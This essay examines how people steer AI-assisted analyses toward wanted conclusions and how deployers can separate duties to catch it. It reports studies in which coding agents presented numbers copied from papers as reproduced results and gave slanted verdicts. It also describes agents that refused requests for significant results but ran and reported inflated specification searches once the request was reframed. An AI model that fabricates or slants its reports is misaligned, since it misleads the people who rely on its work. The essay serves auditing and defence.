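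The largest of these experiments gives less support to the idea that people use a machine as cover. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one.

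That result suggests a more ordinary explanation for some apparent selective adherence. If a recruiter's preference and the machine's grade each influence the choice by a fixed amount, the recruiter will agree with the machine more often when the two coincide, even without trusting it more in those cases. A deployer can therefore infer little from the fact that a manager usually accepts AI ratings that suit them. The deployer has more reason to question a manager who accepts the assistant's ratings for eleven people and overrides only the one for an analyst they have quarrelled with, though the manager may know something about the analyst that the assistant doesn't.

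### Who gets the blame

Operators might also use a machine because they expect people to blame it if the conclusion is wrong. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found roughly the opposite. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had, for example, discriminated against applicants, and were not told which member was at fault. In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The effects ranged from small to fairly large (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations) and appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Participants apparently responded this way because they saw the AI as less free to act otherwise.

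Nyilasy and colleagues used imagined scenarios and did not preregister their hypotheses and analysis (commit to them publicly beforehand). Their comparison was also with a human teammate, who is unusually easy to share blame with, while an operator's real alternative is often to write the report alone. Survey experiments about judges come closer to that choice. When a judge released a drunk driver who went on to kill somebody, Americans blamed the judge no less if an algorithm had recommended release than if the judge had decided alone.

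Organisations don't seem to escape blame either. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm rather than an official had discriminated. But in laboratory research, people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated it to another person. The results may conflict because a person who hands over the whole decision seems further from the harm than one who works alongside the machine. If so, saying "the assistant concluded" would protect an operator better than saying "I used the assistant".

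The blame operators expect drives their behaviour, but none of these experiments measured it. In the humanities grants case, the government's lawyers evidently thought that pointing to ChatGPT was worth trying, and the judge rejected that argument. An operator can make the same misjudgement. Operators also escape blame whenever nobody discovers that the conclusion was wrong, and what matters then is whether readers believed it.

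### Whether readers trust an AI label

Research has not settled whether people trust an analysis more because a machine produced it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The paper also reviews earlier studies that found the opposite: people preferred friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes, followed a doctor more readily than a computer when they imagined themselves as patients, and returned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

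Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-examined an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which participants read advice before a task that gave them a chance to lie. Advice that encouraged lying raised dishonesty by about 15% compared with no advice, and advice that encouraged honesty had no significant effect. Telling participants whether an AI or a person had written the advice made no difference, so they seem to have used the advice that gave them permission to lie regardless of its source.

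Real decisions may be harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw an algorithmic score beside each application, produced by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed substantially. The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues were also hard to sway. An applicant with a clearly better grade from the AI won only about 55% of the time, although most participants would have earned more by following the AI.

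But both groups could see the applicant's details. A personnel officer who receives a laundered review may have no other information, and the review will contain arguments and examples as well as a score. These null results are therefore only mildly reassuring. They suggest giving the reader the underlying record along with the analysis, which would also make omissions easier to spot.

Even then, the reviewer's own attitudes matter. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people review applicant scores that supposedly came from a hiring algorithm. When the scores were biased, about 60% of participants said they had not noticed, although as a group they corrected biased scores more than unbiased ones. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the disadvantaged applicants were more likely to miss the bias. A second reviewer's sign-off adds little if that reviewer already agrees with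 the manager about the analyst.

### Small stakes and anonymous participants

A participant in the die-roll task could gain 25 cents by lying and had no job to lose, whereas a manager may get rid of a disliked colleague but risks dismissal. The larger gain should encourage dishonesty and the larger risk should discourage it, so the honesty rates can't tell us how many employees steer AI tools to conclusions they have already chosen. The comparisons between conditions probably apply better to the workplace, since people with a reputation to protect should want to avoid stating an outright lie at least as much as the participants did. Köbis and colleagues note that cheating in the die-roll task predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

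The participants knew which number the die had shown. A manager judging an analyst's performance has no such number, and can much more easily believe that the answer they want is the right one, as the staffer in Bellingham apparently did. Employees may also think they are doing what the organisation wants. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants in a die-roll experiment have no employer to serve, so the experiment may understate how readily loyal staff would steer an analysis.

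None of these experiments tested the effect of discipline. Employees who know that the company reads their prompts may cheat less, or they may keep cheating and word their requests more carefully. More careful wording would make the log look cleaner after a crackdown even if the reviews were no fairer.

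## Experiments on models: how easily the answer can be steered

Careful wording keeps evidence of steering out of a log, but it only helps an operator if the request still gets the wanted answer. Researchers can measure how mild a request can be and still work by giving a model the same data many times and changing only the prompt. Most of these experiments use statistical questions from the social sciences. A performance review is less constrained than a statistical test, so the percentages don't apply to it, though the ways of steering mostly do.

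### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied text labelling, a routine research task. For example, a political scientist might want to know whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A large language model (LLM) labels each passage, and a statistical test compares the two parties. By convention, the difference is *significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time.

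Before any of this, the researcher has to choose a model, a wording for the prompt, settings such as how random the output should be, and a way of turning answers into labels. Each combination of these choices is a configuration. Baumann and colleagues speak of "LLM hacking" whenever a configuration leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anybody intended it. Let L(φ) be 1 if configuration φ leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 if it leads to the right one. They then define two quantities:

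- *Risk* is the average of L(φ) over all reasonable configurations. It is the chance that a researcher who picks one at random ends up with a wrong conclusion.
- *Feasibility* concerns one particular wrong conclusion. It is 1 if at least one reasonable configuration produces that conclusion, and 0 if none does.

If three of ten reasonable configurations show a difference between the parties that doesn't exist, the risk of a false finding is 30%. The false finding is still feasible, because a manipulator needs only one of those three configurations.

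To measure both, Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses that social scientists might examine. Where there was no real effect, at least one configuration produced a significant one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where there was a real effect, some configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases, and in 68.3% some configuration produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The manipulator needed only the listed models and a few paraphrased prompts, all of which would look reasonable in a methods section. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the manipulated analysis is "virtually undetectable" afterwards.

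Those figures assume that the manipulator can try all 18 models, some of them very small and error-prone. If an employer provides only one or two assistants, the manipulator has far fewer models to choose from. The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors, compared with 21% for the nature of the task, which suggests that paraphrasing alone is less effective than switching models. This evidence is only suggestive because it reflects the average effect of wording, while a manipulator looks for the unusual wording that has a larger effect.

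### Errors without intent

Even without deliberate manipulation, the most capable models in the study led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models for about half. The error rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some configurations. It approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones.

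A wrong result therefore doesn't prove manipulation. Very roughly, a determined manipulator could get a given false finding more than nine times in ten, while an honest researcher would reach some wrong conclusion about three times in ten. A wrong conclusion is thus only about three times as likely to come from a given manipulator as from a given honest researcher, so it is weak evidence of manipulation if manipulators are rare. If the manager from the earlier example has an assistant sort 200 client messages into complaints and other messages, and the analyst finds the count far too high, the manager could easily have got that count with the first prompt they tried.

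The same experiment suggests a partial safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's intent. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Reading 100 of the client messages may tell a reviewer more about the analyst than studying the assistant's classification of all 200.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer labelling mistakes. However, later research has mostly studied *coding agents*, language models that can open files, write and run code, look at the results and revise their work. A coding agent does the whole analysis, so it also chooses which data to include, which factors to adjust for and which statistical method to use. Each combination of these choices is a *specification*, and many questions have hundreds of defensible specifications.

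In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They specified the exact quantity that every run had to estimate. Runs with identical instructions still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on a question about television news and political views, they even disagreed about the direction of the effect. Evidently, the choice of specification can still change the conclusion, even with better models.

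### What two agents refused

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested whether two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would search for a significant result on request. Across 640 sessions, the agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts varied in how they framed the research and how hard they pressed for a significant finding.

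*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and even when the user asked for significant results, a request they refused as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search across specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents stopped refusing, worked through many specifications systematically and reported inflated effects. The office counterpart would be a manager who asks for the full range of ratings the record could support and copies only the lowest into the form.

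The reworded request is hard to block because honest analysts make it too. It is good practice to try several specifications and report the range of results. Trying several becomes selective reporting only if the reader doesn't see that range, and when the request is made, the model has no information about what the operator will pass on.

The estimates rose more in studies that left more decisions to the analyst, because the agents had more room to inflate the effect. A deployer can leave operators fewer choices to exploit by using a review template that fixes the period, the documents and the criteria.

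### The estimate and the verdict

An operator might steer at least two parts of an analysis. The *estimate* is what the data show, such as the size of an effect or the number of late reports. The *verdict* is the conclusion drawn from the estimate, such as "the hypothesis is supported" or "below expectations". A *decision rule* sets in advance which estimates lead to which verdict. For a performance review, the rule might be that more than four late reports in a year means "below expectations" on reliability.

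Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that a prompt can change the verdict while barely changing the estimates. They had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. Each agent did the whole task 20 times with an ordinary prompt and 20 times with a *confirmatory* prompt. The confirmatory prompt asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, without asking for anything false.

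| Claude Code, 20 runs per prompt | Ordinary prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates significantly in the hypothesis's favour | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Plans that contained a decision rule | 11 | 8 |
| Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Verdicts that the hypothesis was supported | 2 | 18 |

Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 10% of runs to 90%, while its estimates changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. With 20 runs per prompt, the experiment could have missed a modest real shift in the estimates, but nothing in them would justify the change in the verdicts. Someone who checked only Claude Code's estimates would have found little wrong. Codex hardly changed on either measure, with its verdicts of support rising from three to five.

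This matters for laundering because busy readers often remember only the verdict. The manager can steer the verdict even if the assistant counts the late reports correctly. Two late reports can support either "meets expectations" or "below expectations" unless somebody has written down which rating they warrant.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to the missing rules. Claude Code rarely relaxed a stated criterion, though three runs did so in fairly obvious ways, such as adding a new counting rule after the results were in. More often, the plan contained no criterion. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without one, at least ten ended in support, compared with two of nine under the ordinary prompt.

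Their own counts show that this can't be the whole explanation. Of the 18 confirmatory runs that ended in support, at most 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule in the plan therefore gave little protection once the prompt asked for supporting results. The sharper change was in the conclusions, where quotations of the rule fell from ten to two.

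### What an auditor can look for

A missing decision rule is still a useful trace, because an auditor doesn't need to know the right answer or guess at motives to check whether the file states what would count as support. But nine of Claude Code's 20 ordinary plans and all of Codex's lacked such a rule. An auditor who treated every missing rule as suspicious would therefore flag all of Codex's ordinary plans.

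A missing rule is more informative if the deployer requires one. A review template could ask the manager to record the threshold for each rating before opening the assistant, and the deployer could set the assistant to repeat that threshold beside its verdict. An auditor could then compare the two. If the threshold was "more than four late reports" but the conclusion is "a concerning pattern of lateness", the auditor can ask the manager why they differ.

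People's conclusions also don't always follow from their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. A gap between estimate and conclusion is a reason to ask the operator about it, and many will have a reasonable answer.

Tone is harder to audit than either. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four invented sets of results, with four different instructions, and collected 480 responses. A second model judged whether each response got the facts wrong or only slanted the language. One set of results convincingly showed no effect. When the prompt asked for the strongest positive case, the model never misstated that finding, but the judge found a slanted tone in 90% of responses. The direction of the slant is unclear, because a separate check for results presented too favourably flagged only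 five of the 480 responses, but checking the facts in such a report would not reveal a slant in either direction.

Asking for harsh criticism did more damage. When the results showed a genuine effect and the prompt told the model to look only for weaknesses, 97% of responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none under the neutral prompt. A manager who asks for a "brutally honest" review might therefore get one that explains away an analyst's good work. Asking for good news was less effective at steering the model. When the study was too small to settle the question, every response to the request for a positive case contained factual errors, but mostly because the model declared a clean null result, which was not the conclusion the user wanted.

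The data also limited how far the prompt could steer the model. In one set of results, a rival explanation accounted for the apparent effect, and none of the 120 responses about that set got the facts wrong under any instruction. An explicit problem in the record seems to keep instructions from changing the model's conclusion. A manager who wants a bad rating therefore has a reason to delete the client emails instead of arguing with the assistant about them.

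### When a stated belief is enough

Stating a belief without requesting a particular result had little clear effect on the agents in the same immigration experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate stayed almost the same for both agents. Verdicts of support rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but both increases could be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had reported somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams, so on this measure the agents were less biased than people.

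Bertran and colleagues found similar results. Telling a model to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis made a large difference, while telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest one. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question, between the most sceptical instruction and the one that openly encouraged p-hacking. A second model that audited the full transcripts rejected many of the worst runs, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

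In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) shifted the results by giving agents a belief alone. They gave Claude Code one of two opposing views on each of four questions, including how immigration affects support for welfare, and told it to use its best statistical judgement, without asking for a particular result. Agents given pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and agents given anti-immigration views tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that there was no relationship to find.

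The designs differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 specifications over ten rounds, seeing the earlier results as it went, and then choose one to report. The two camps had nearly identical results after the first round, but the gap between them grew over later rounds and again when each agent chose its final specification. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide a biased choice among them. They also compared a belief with no belief, which is a weaker contrast than two opposing beliefs. The two studies used different models too, though Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex.

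Search may not be the only cause, but a belief seems to matter most when the agent has many chances to act on it and must give a single answer.

 The costs are low, since each of these analyses took about 15 minutes and $1.68.

Miao and colleagues placed the belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. A manager could do the same by describing the analyst as unreliable in the assistant's saved settings, and that description may not appear in a log of typed messages. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models' agreement with a user also depends partly on whether the user phrases the same content as a question or as a statement of belief.

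Reading the finished report is a poor way to detect steering. A reviewing model found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports from Miao and colleagues' agents. People with doctoral-level statistical training checked 40 of the reports, and 78% of those passed with a majority of their reviewers. The reviewers saw roughly what a published paper would include, with the chosen specification but not the 99 others. They also agreed with each other only weakly, so a second opinion on the same summary might differ for reasons unrelated to steering.

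### The expected answer in the file

An operator can also reveal the wanted answer by attaching it. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 221 tasks that involved rerunning the original code on the original data from 54 published papers and reporting the results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because material was missing, and the correct response was to say so. When given only the code and data, both agents recognised all ten in every run.

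The researchers then gave the agents the published paper and a confirmatory prompt, asking for results that matched the paper as closely as possible. Overall accuracy stayed at about 94% for Claude Code and rose from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex, which gave up less often. On the impossible tasks, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. In the failed cases, the agents copied numbers from the paper and presented them as results they had reproduced.

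The confirmatory prompt explains only part of the drop. With the paper attached but no such prompt, Claude Code had already fallen to 63.3% on those tasks, slightly below its score with the prompt. Codex had fallen only to 90%, so the prompt seems to have made a real difference there. Ten tasks with three runs each are too few for fine comparisons, but seeing the expected answer was apparently enough to lower Claude Code's score.

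People often attach expected answers for innocent reasons. A manager might include last year's review as a model for the format, and the assistant might copy last year's rating where this year's record contains little evidence. The log would show an ordinary attachment and a polite request. Measuring overall accuracy on answerable questions would not reveal these errors either, because they appear where the evidence is missing.

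### Refusal as a first defence

Refusal by the model requires nothing from the deployer and works before any harm is done. In the Stanford experiment, Claude Code and Codex refused direct demands for significant results. An operator who is refused at least learns that the request looks like misconduct, and some will stop there, particularly those who hadn't thought of it that way.

How often a model refuses depends on who made it. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. All 13 models could be used for fraud or junk science. Anthropic's Claude models resisted repeated requests best, and xAI's Grok models and early versions of OpenAI's GPT did worst. An operator with a personal account can take a refused request to a model that will fulfill it, and the employer's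 log will show the refusal but not the later request.

Models comply more readily when the request is polite. The prompts that worked in these experiments asked for thoroughness, a range of defensible alternatives, severe criticism or a strong finding, and none asked for a lie. Newer models can still be steered this way. When Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked for one compelling and defensible finding in data with no real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. A single test chosen beforehand would produce one about 5% of the time.

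Making models refuse more of these requests would be a mistake in most workplaces because it would block good analytical habits. People who ask for alternative specifications are usually checking whether a result is fragile, and people who ask for severe criticism often want to improve a draft. It might be better for the model to comply and report the full range of results, including how many specifications it tried and how many supported the opposite conclusion. The operator could still delete that paragraph, but anyone who compared the final document with the log could see the deletion.

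Refusal might also push operators towards vaguer requests. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated far more when they could set a general goal than when they had to spell out the lie. If a model refuses explicit requests but accepts vague ones, operators are pushed towards the kind that troubles them least. Nobody has tested this with real employees, and the opposite is possible, since a refusal may make people realize what they are asking for.

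A refusal is useful to an investigator, whatever its effect on the operator. An honest analyst has little reason to request a fabricated result and, after being refused, send a gentler version of the same request two minutes later. The Bellingham log contains no such sequence because ChatGPT complied at once. If a stricter model had refused, the staffer might have reconsidered, or the city's log would have contained both the refused request and a reworded one.

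An operator can steer the conclusion by deleting emails, discarding runs or changing ratings in a word processor, and the model has no reason to refuse because the request it receives is reasonable.

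## What fraud control teaches about separation of duties

If an operator deletes emails from a file before giving it to a model, the model can't flag the deletion, but a colleague who handled the file might. Accountants have long divided work so that colleagues can notice theft, and there is far more evidence on employee theft than on AI tools.

### How employee fraud comes to light

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators. It covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud from 143 countries and territories. Occupational fraud means enriching oneself by deliberately misusing an employer's resources. The median case ran for 12 months before detection and cost $104,000.

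Tips uncovered 43% of the cases. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13%, and automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%. External auditors found only 2%, although they checked the financial statements of 83% of the organisations. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and vendors.

The 3% probably understates what automated monitoring achieves. When software blocks a duplicate payment, there is nothing to investigate, so the survey doesn't count it. An alert may also lead to an internal audit, which is then credited with finding the fraud. The frauds that monitoring did find had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips. Still, about half of the organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring, and in the great majority of those cases another method found the fraud first.

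The sample has other biases. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the median loss is higher than it would be for all frauds. Examiners also had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Tips often name somebody, so this requirement may raise the share of cases detected by tips. Undetected frauds are missing from the sample.

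ACFE also compares organisations with and without each of 18 controls. Median losses were 55% lower where managers reviewed accounts and transactions, 53% lower with proactive data monitoring and 50% lower with surprise audits. These are correlations, and an organisation that holds surprise audits probably does many other things well. ACFE's claim that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip is misleading. It is based on the finding that 71% of the employees who submitted one had received training. But 67% of the organisations offered training, so trained employees would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if it had no effect. Allowing for that, trained employees were roughly 20% more likely to submit a successful tip, and even that may be too high, since large employers train their staff more often than small ones.

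Separation of duties is not among the 18 controls, so the survey does not estimate its effect. The nearest evidence is examiners' judgment of the main weakness behind each fraud. They named a lack of internal controls in a third of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%.

The motive for laundering may not be money, as the Bellingham case suggests, so the most common warning sign in the survey, living beyond one's means, is of little use. The closest match to laundering is corruption, which includes bid rigging and appeared in 83% of the cases where the perpetrator worked in purchasing. Theft also tends to leave a gap between the books and the bank account, which somebody eventually tries to reconcile. A slanted performance review leaves no such gap, so tips probably matter even more for laundering than for theft, but a manager working alone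 with an AI assistant has no witness who could provide one.

### How the division works and how it fails

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can start, carry out, approve and record it. Suppose a company buys office furniture. One employee requests the purchase, another approves it, a third confirms that the furniture arrived, a fourth pays the invoice, and a fifth compares the bank statement with the books. An employee who did all five jobs could invent a supplier, approve its invoice, pay it and record the money as spent on desks. If the jobs are divided, that employee has to fool or recruit the others. Each employee also needs their own source of information, because someone who approves payments after seeing only the invoice will approve a well-made fake.

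The US government's framework for such controls is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which is issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The current revision took effect with fiscal year 2026 and adds guidance on fraud, among other risks. Federal executive agencies have to follow it. Carrie Morrison, who oversaw the revision, points out that state and local governments and nonprofits may adopt it too. A city that wants to prevent another case like Bellingham's can therefore base its rules on the Green Book.

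People can defeat separation of duties by colluding. In ACFE's survey, 49% of cases involved two or more perpetrators. The median loss was $55,000 for a single perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. Where nobody can steal alone, every theft that still happens involves partners, so the 49% figure doesn't mean that separating duties fails half the time. With AI analyses, the partners may not need to conspire. If the whole team already thinks the analyst is unreliable, a slanted review can pass through four people without any of them feeling that they did something wrong.

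Override is simpler. A manager tells a subordinate to skip a step, and the subordinate does. In an AI workflow, the manager might say, "Run it again with the shorter file, I'll explain later."

Small teams often can't divide the work. Among organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 41% had management review, compared with 79% of larger ones, and the small organisations' median loss of $126,000 was the highest of any size group. One substitute is compulsory leave, during which somebody else does the job for a week or two and sees how it has been done. Only 8% of the small organisations required leave or rotated jobs. For AI work, the stand-in would need access to the absent person's sessions and files. Large organisations can also have duties that are separated only on paper, for example when four people hold four roles but share one password.

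### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Separating roles does little good if the person making the assessment depends on the person who wants a particular result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest evidence for this, from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking them all. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to ordinary plants and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant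 within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
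- Engineering colleges that didn't compete for this work repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants, particularly the dirtiest, responded by polluting less.

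An 80% drop is large for a change in who hires and pays whom, but the researchers tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat visits. A deployer who copies only the easiest part, perhaps by rotating the staff who run the AI tool, shouldn't expect a similar improvement.

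Another difference is that the engineers could remeasure the same chimney with the same instrument, whereas no instrument measures whether an analyst "meets expectations". A second assessor can therefore show that the record doesn't support a rating but often can't establish the right one.

The trial still suggests two precautions for AI work. The deployer should choose the tool, because an operator who can choose among several assistants is like a plant choosing its own auditor. And if a colleague runs the tool on a manager's behalf, that manager shouldn't decide the colleague's bonus.

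### Appraisers who knew the price

US home appraisal shows what can go wrong after assessors gain formal independence. A mortgage lender needs an appraisal to avoid lending more than a home is worth, but its sales staff want the loan to go through, and a valuation below the agreed price can stop it. Before 2009, lenders could pick the appraiser. *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) describes how the lender Washington Mutual pressed an appraisal company for high valuations until the company drew up a list of "proven accepted" appraisers.

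The code named in Ding and Nakamura's title came out of a lawsuit by New York's attorney general and took effect in May 2009. It covered loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that dominate the mortgage market. Lenders had to keep appraisals completely independent of the staff who produced loans, and those staff could no longer influence the valuation. Congress replaced the code in 2010 but wrote appraiser independence into federal law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022).

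The code had a modest effect. Ding and Nakamura compared covered loans with others before and after it took effect. The share of appraisals below the agreed price rose by at least 2.1 percentage points, and the share 5% or more above it fell, but valuations remained inflated on average. Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao found in *Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* that inflated valuations in refinancing fell by 16% at large lenders, mostly in certain kinds of local market.

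The effect was limited partly because appraisers could still see the price. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) studied 8,533 foreclosed homes, each valued by two appraisers within six months, with no alterations in between. The first appraiser worked before there was a buyer. The second worked for the buyer's lender and knew the contract price. The second valuation was 4.2% higher on average, after adjusting for changes in local prices.

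The methods appraisers used to reach the higher figure resemble those seen in the experiments on coding agents. An appraiser picks recent sales of similar homes, adjusts their prices for differences such as an extra bathroom, and weights the results to produce a single value. Appraisers who knew the contract price tended to choose more expensive comparisons and adjust them further upwards. If a plain average would still have fallen short of the contract price, they gave more weight to the higher prices. Each of these choices might look defensible on its own. *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019) finds that the weights were the main source of bias, and that appraisers were also more likely to bias valuations for loan officers and brokers they often worked with.

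A contract price is evidence of value because it shows what a buyer agreed to pay, so an honest appraiser should move somewhat towards it. But buyers sometimes overpay, so a fair number of honest valuations should still fall below the price. In practice, well under 10% did. The share of valuations at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to about 94% in 2009, but by 2015 it had nearly returned to its pre-reform average.

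For a deployer, this means dividing information as well as tasks. The colleague who assembles the analyst's file shouldn't know which rating the manager hopes for, and the request to the assistant shouldn't include it. This precaution takes very little effort, and it also guards against sincere bias, which rules about pressure and bribes don't address.

### A quality rule for valuation software

US regulators have already applied some of these ideas to automated valuation models, computer tools that estimate a home's price from data on properties and sales, without an appraiser. The valuation independence rule for human appraisers doesn't apply to these models, but a separate rule covers their use in certain mortgage decisions. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) says that rule has been in force since 1 October 2025.

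The CFPB's *Agencies issue final rule to help ensure credibility and integrity* lists five aims. Institutions need policies and controls designed to make the estimates trustworthy, prevent data tampering and minimize conflicts of interest. They must also test and review a random sample, and follow anti-discrimination laws. The FDIC, one of the bank regulators behind the rule, explains that Congress itself required the first four.

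The law already recognises that people can use a program with no stake in an outcome to get the result they want. A lender can't argue with a valuation model, but can get a higher price from it by overstating the floor area. With an AI assistant, people can both tamper with the data and argue for the answer they want, so there is even more reason to apply the same requirements.

The rule is less useful as a guide to procedure. National Mortgage News' *Automated appraisal valuation rules finalized* reports that each institution may set its own procedures according to its size and risk. This means small lenders don't need a compliance department, but it also lets a lender that doesn't want to find problems choose a small sample and an undemanding reviewer. A deployer that borrows the five aims should write down how many analyses it will test and who will test them.

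### Dividing an AI analysis

Suppose a city wants to use an AI assistant to compare bids for billing software. The project manager has watched the demonstrations and has a favourite. Under a full separation of duties, five other parties would share the work.

| Who | Task | Steering this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing officer | writes the question, the criteria and the decision rule before any bids arrive | leading instructions |
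| Records clerk | assembles every complete bid and removes the bidders' names | omitted or altered inputs |
| IT analyst | runs the fixed question three times and forwards all three answers | repeated runs with selective reporting |
| Selection committee | reads the answers beside the bids and decides | an unexplained change of verdict |
| Auditor from another department | reruns a random one in five of such analyses from the original files | collusion among the others |

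The decision rule might be to recommend the cheapest bid that meets every mandatory requirement and scores at least 70 out of 100 for service. The IT analyst can't change the wording. If a criterion is ambiguous, the analyst sends it back to the purchasing officer, who corrects it for all the bids and records the change. Without a procedure like this, people will make unrecorded corrections, and an auditor won't be able to tell those from steering. The committee may reject the assistant's recommendation, but it has to give reasons in its own name.

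The scheme is weakest at the first step. It would have stopped the same person in Bellingham from drafting the requirements and scoring the bids, but the slant entered through the requirements. A purchasing officer who copied the project manager's list into the question would have included the clause meant to exclude Origin, and everyone after that would have applied it faithfully. So the officer needs to ask what each requirement is for and which vendors it would rule out. Someone who knows the market could probably answer in an afternoon. A requirement that rules out the favourite's main rival should be discussed at more length.

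Removing names is also imperfect, because a committee member or a model may recognise a product from its description. It is still worth doing, since the clerk can do it quickly.

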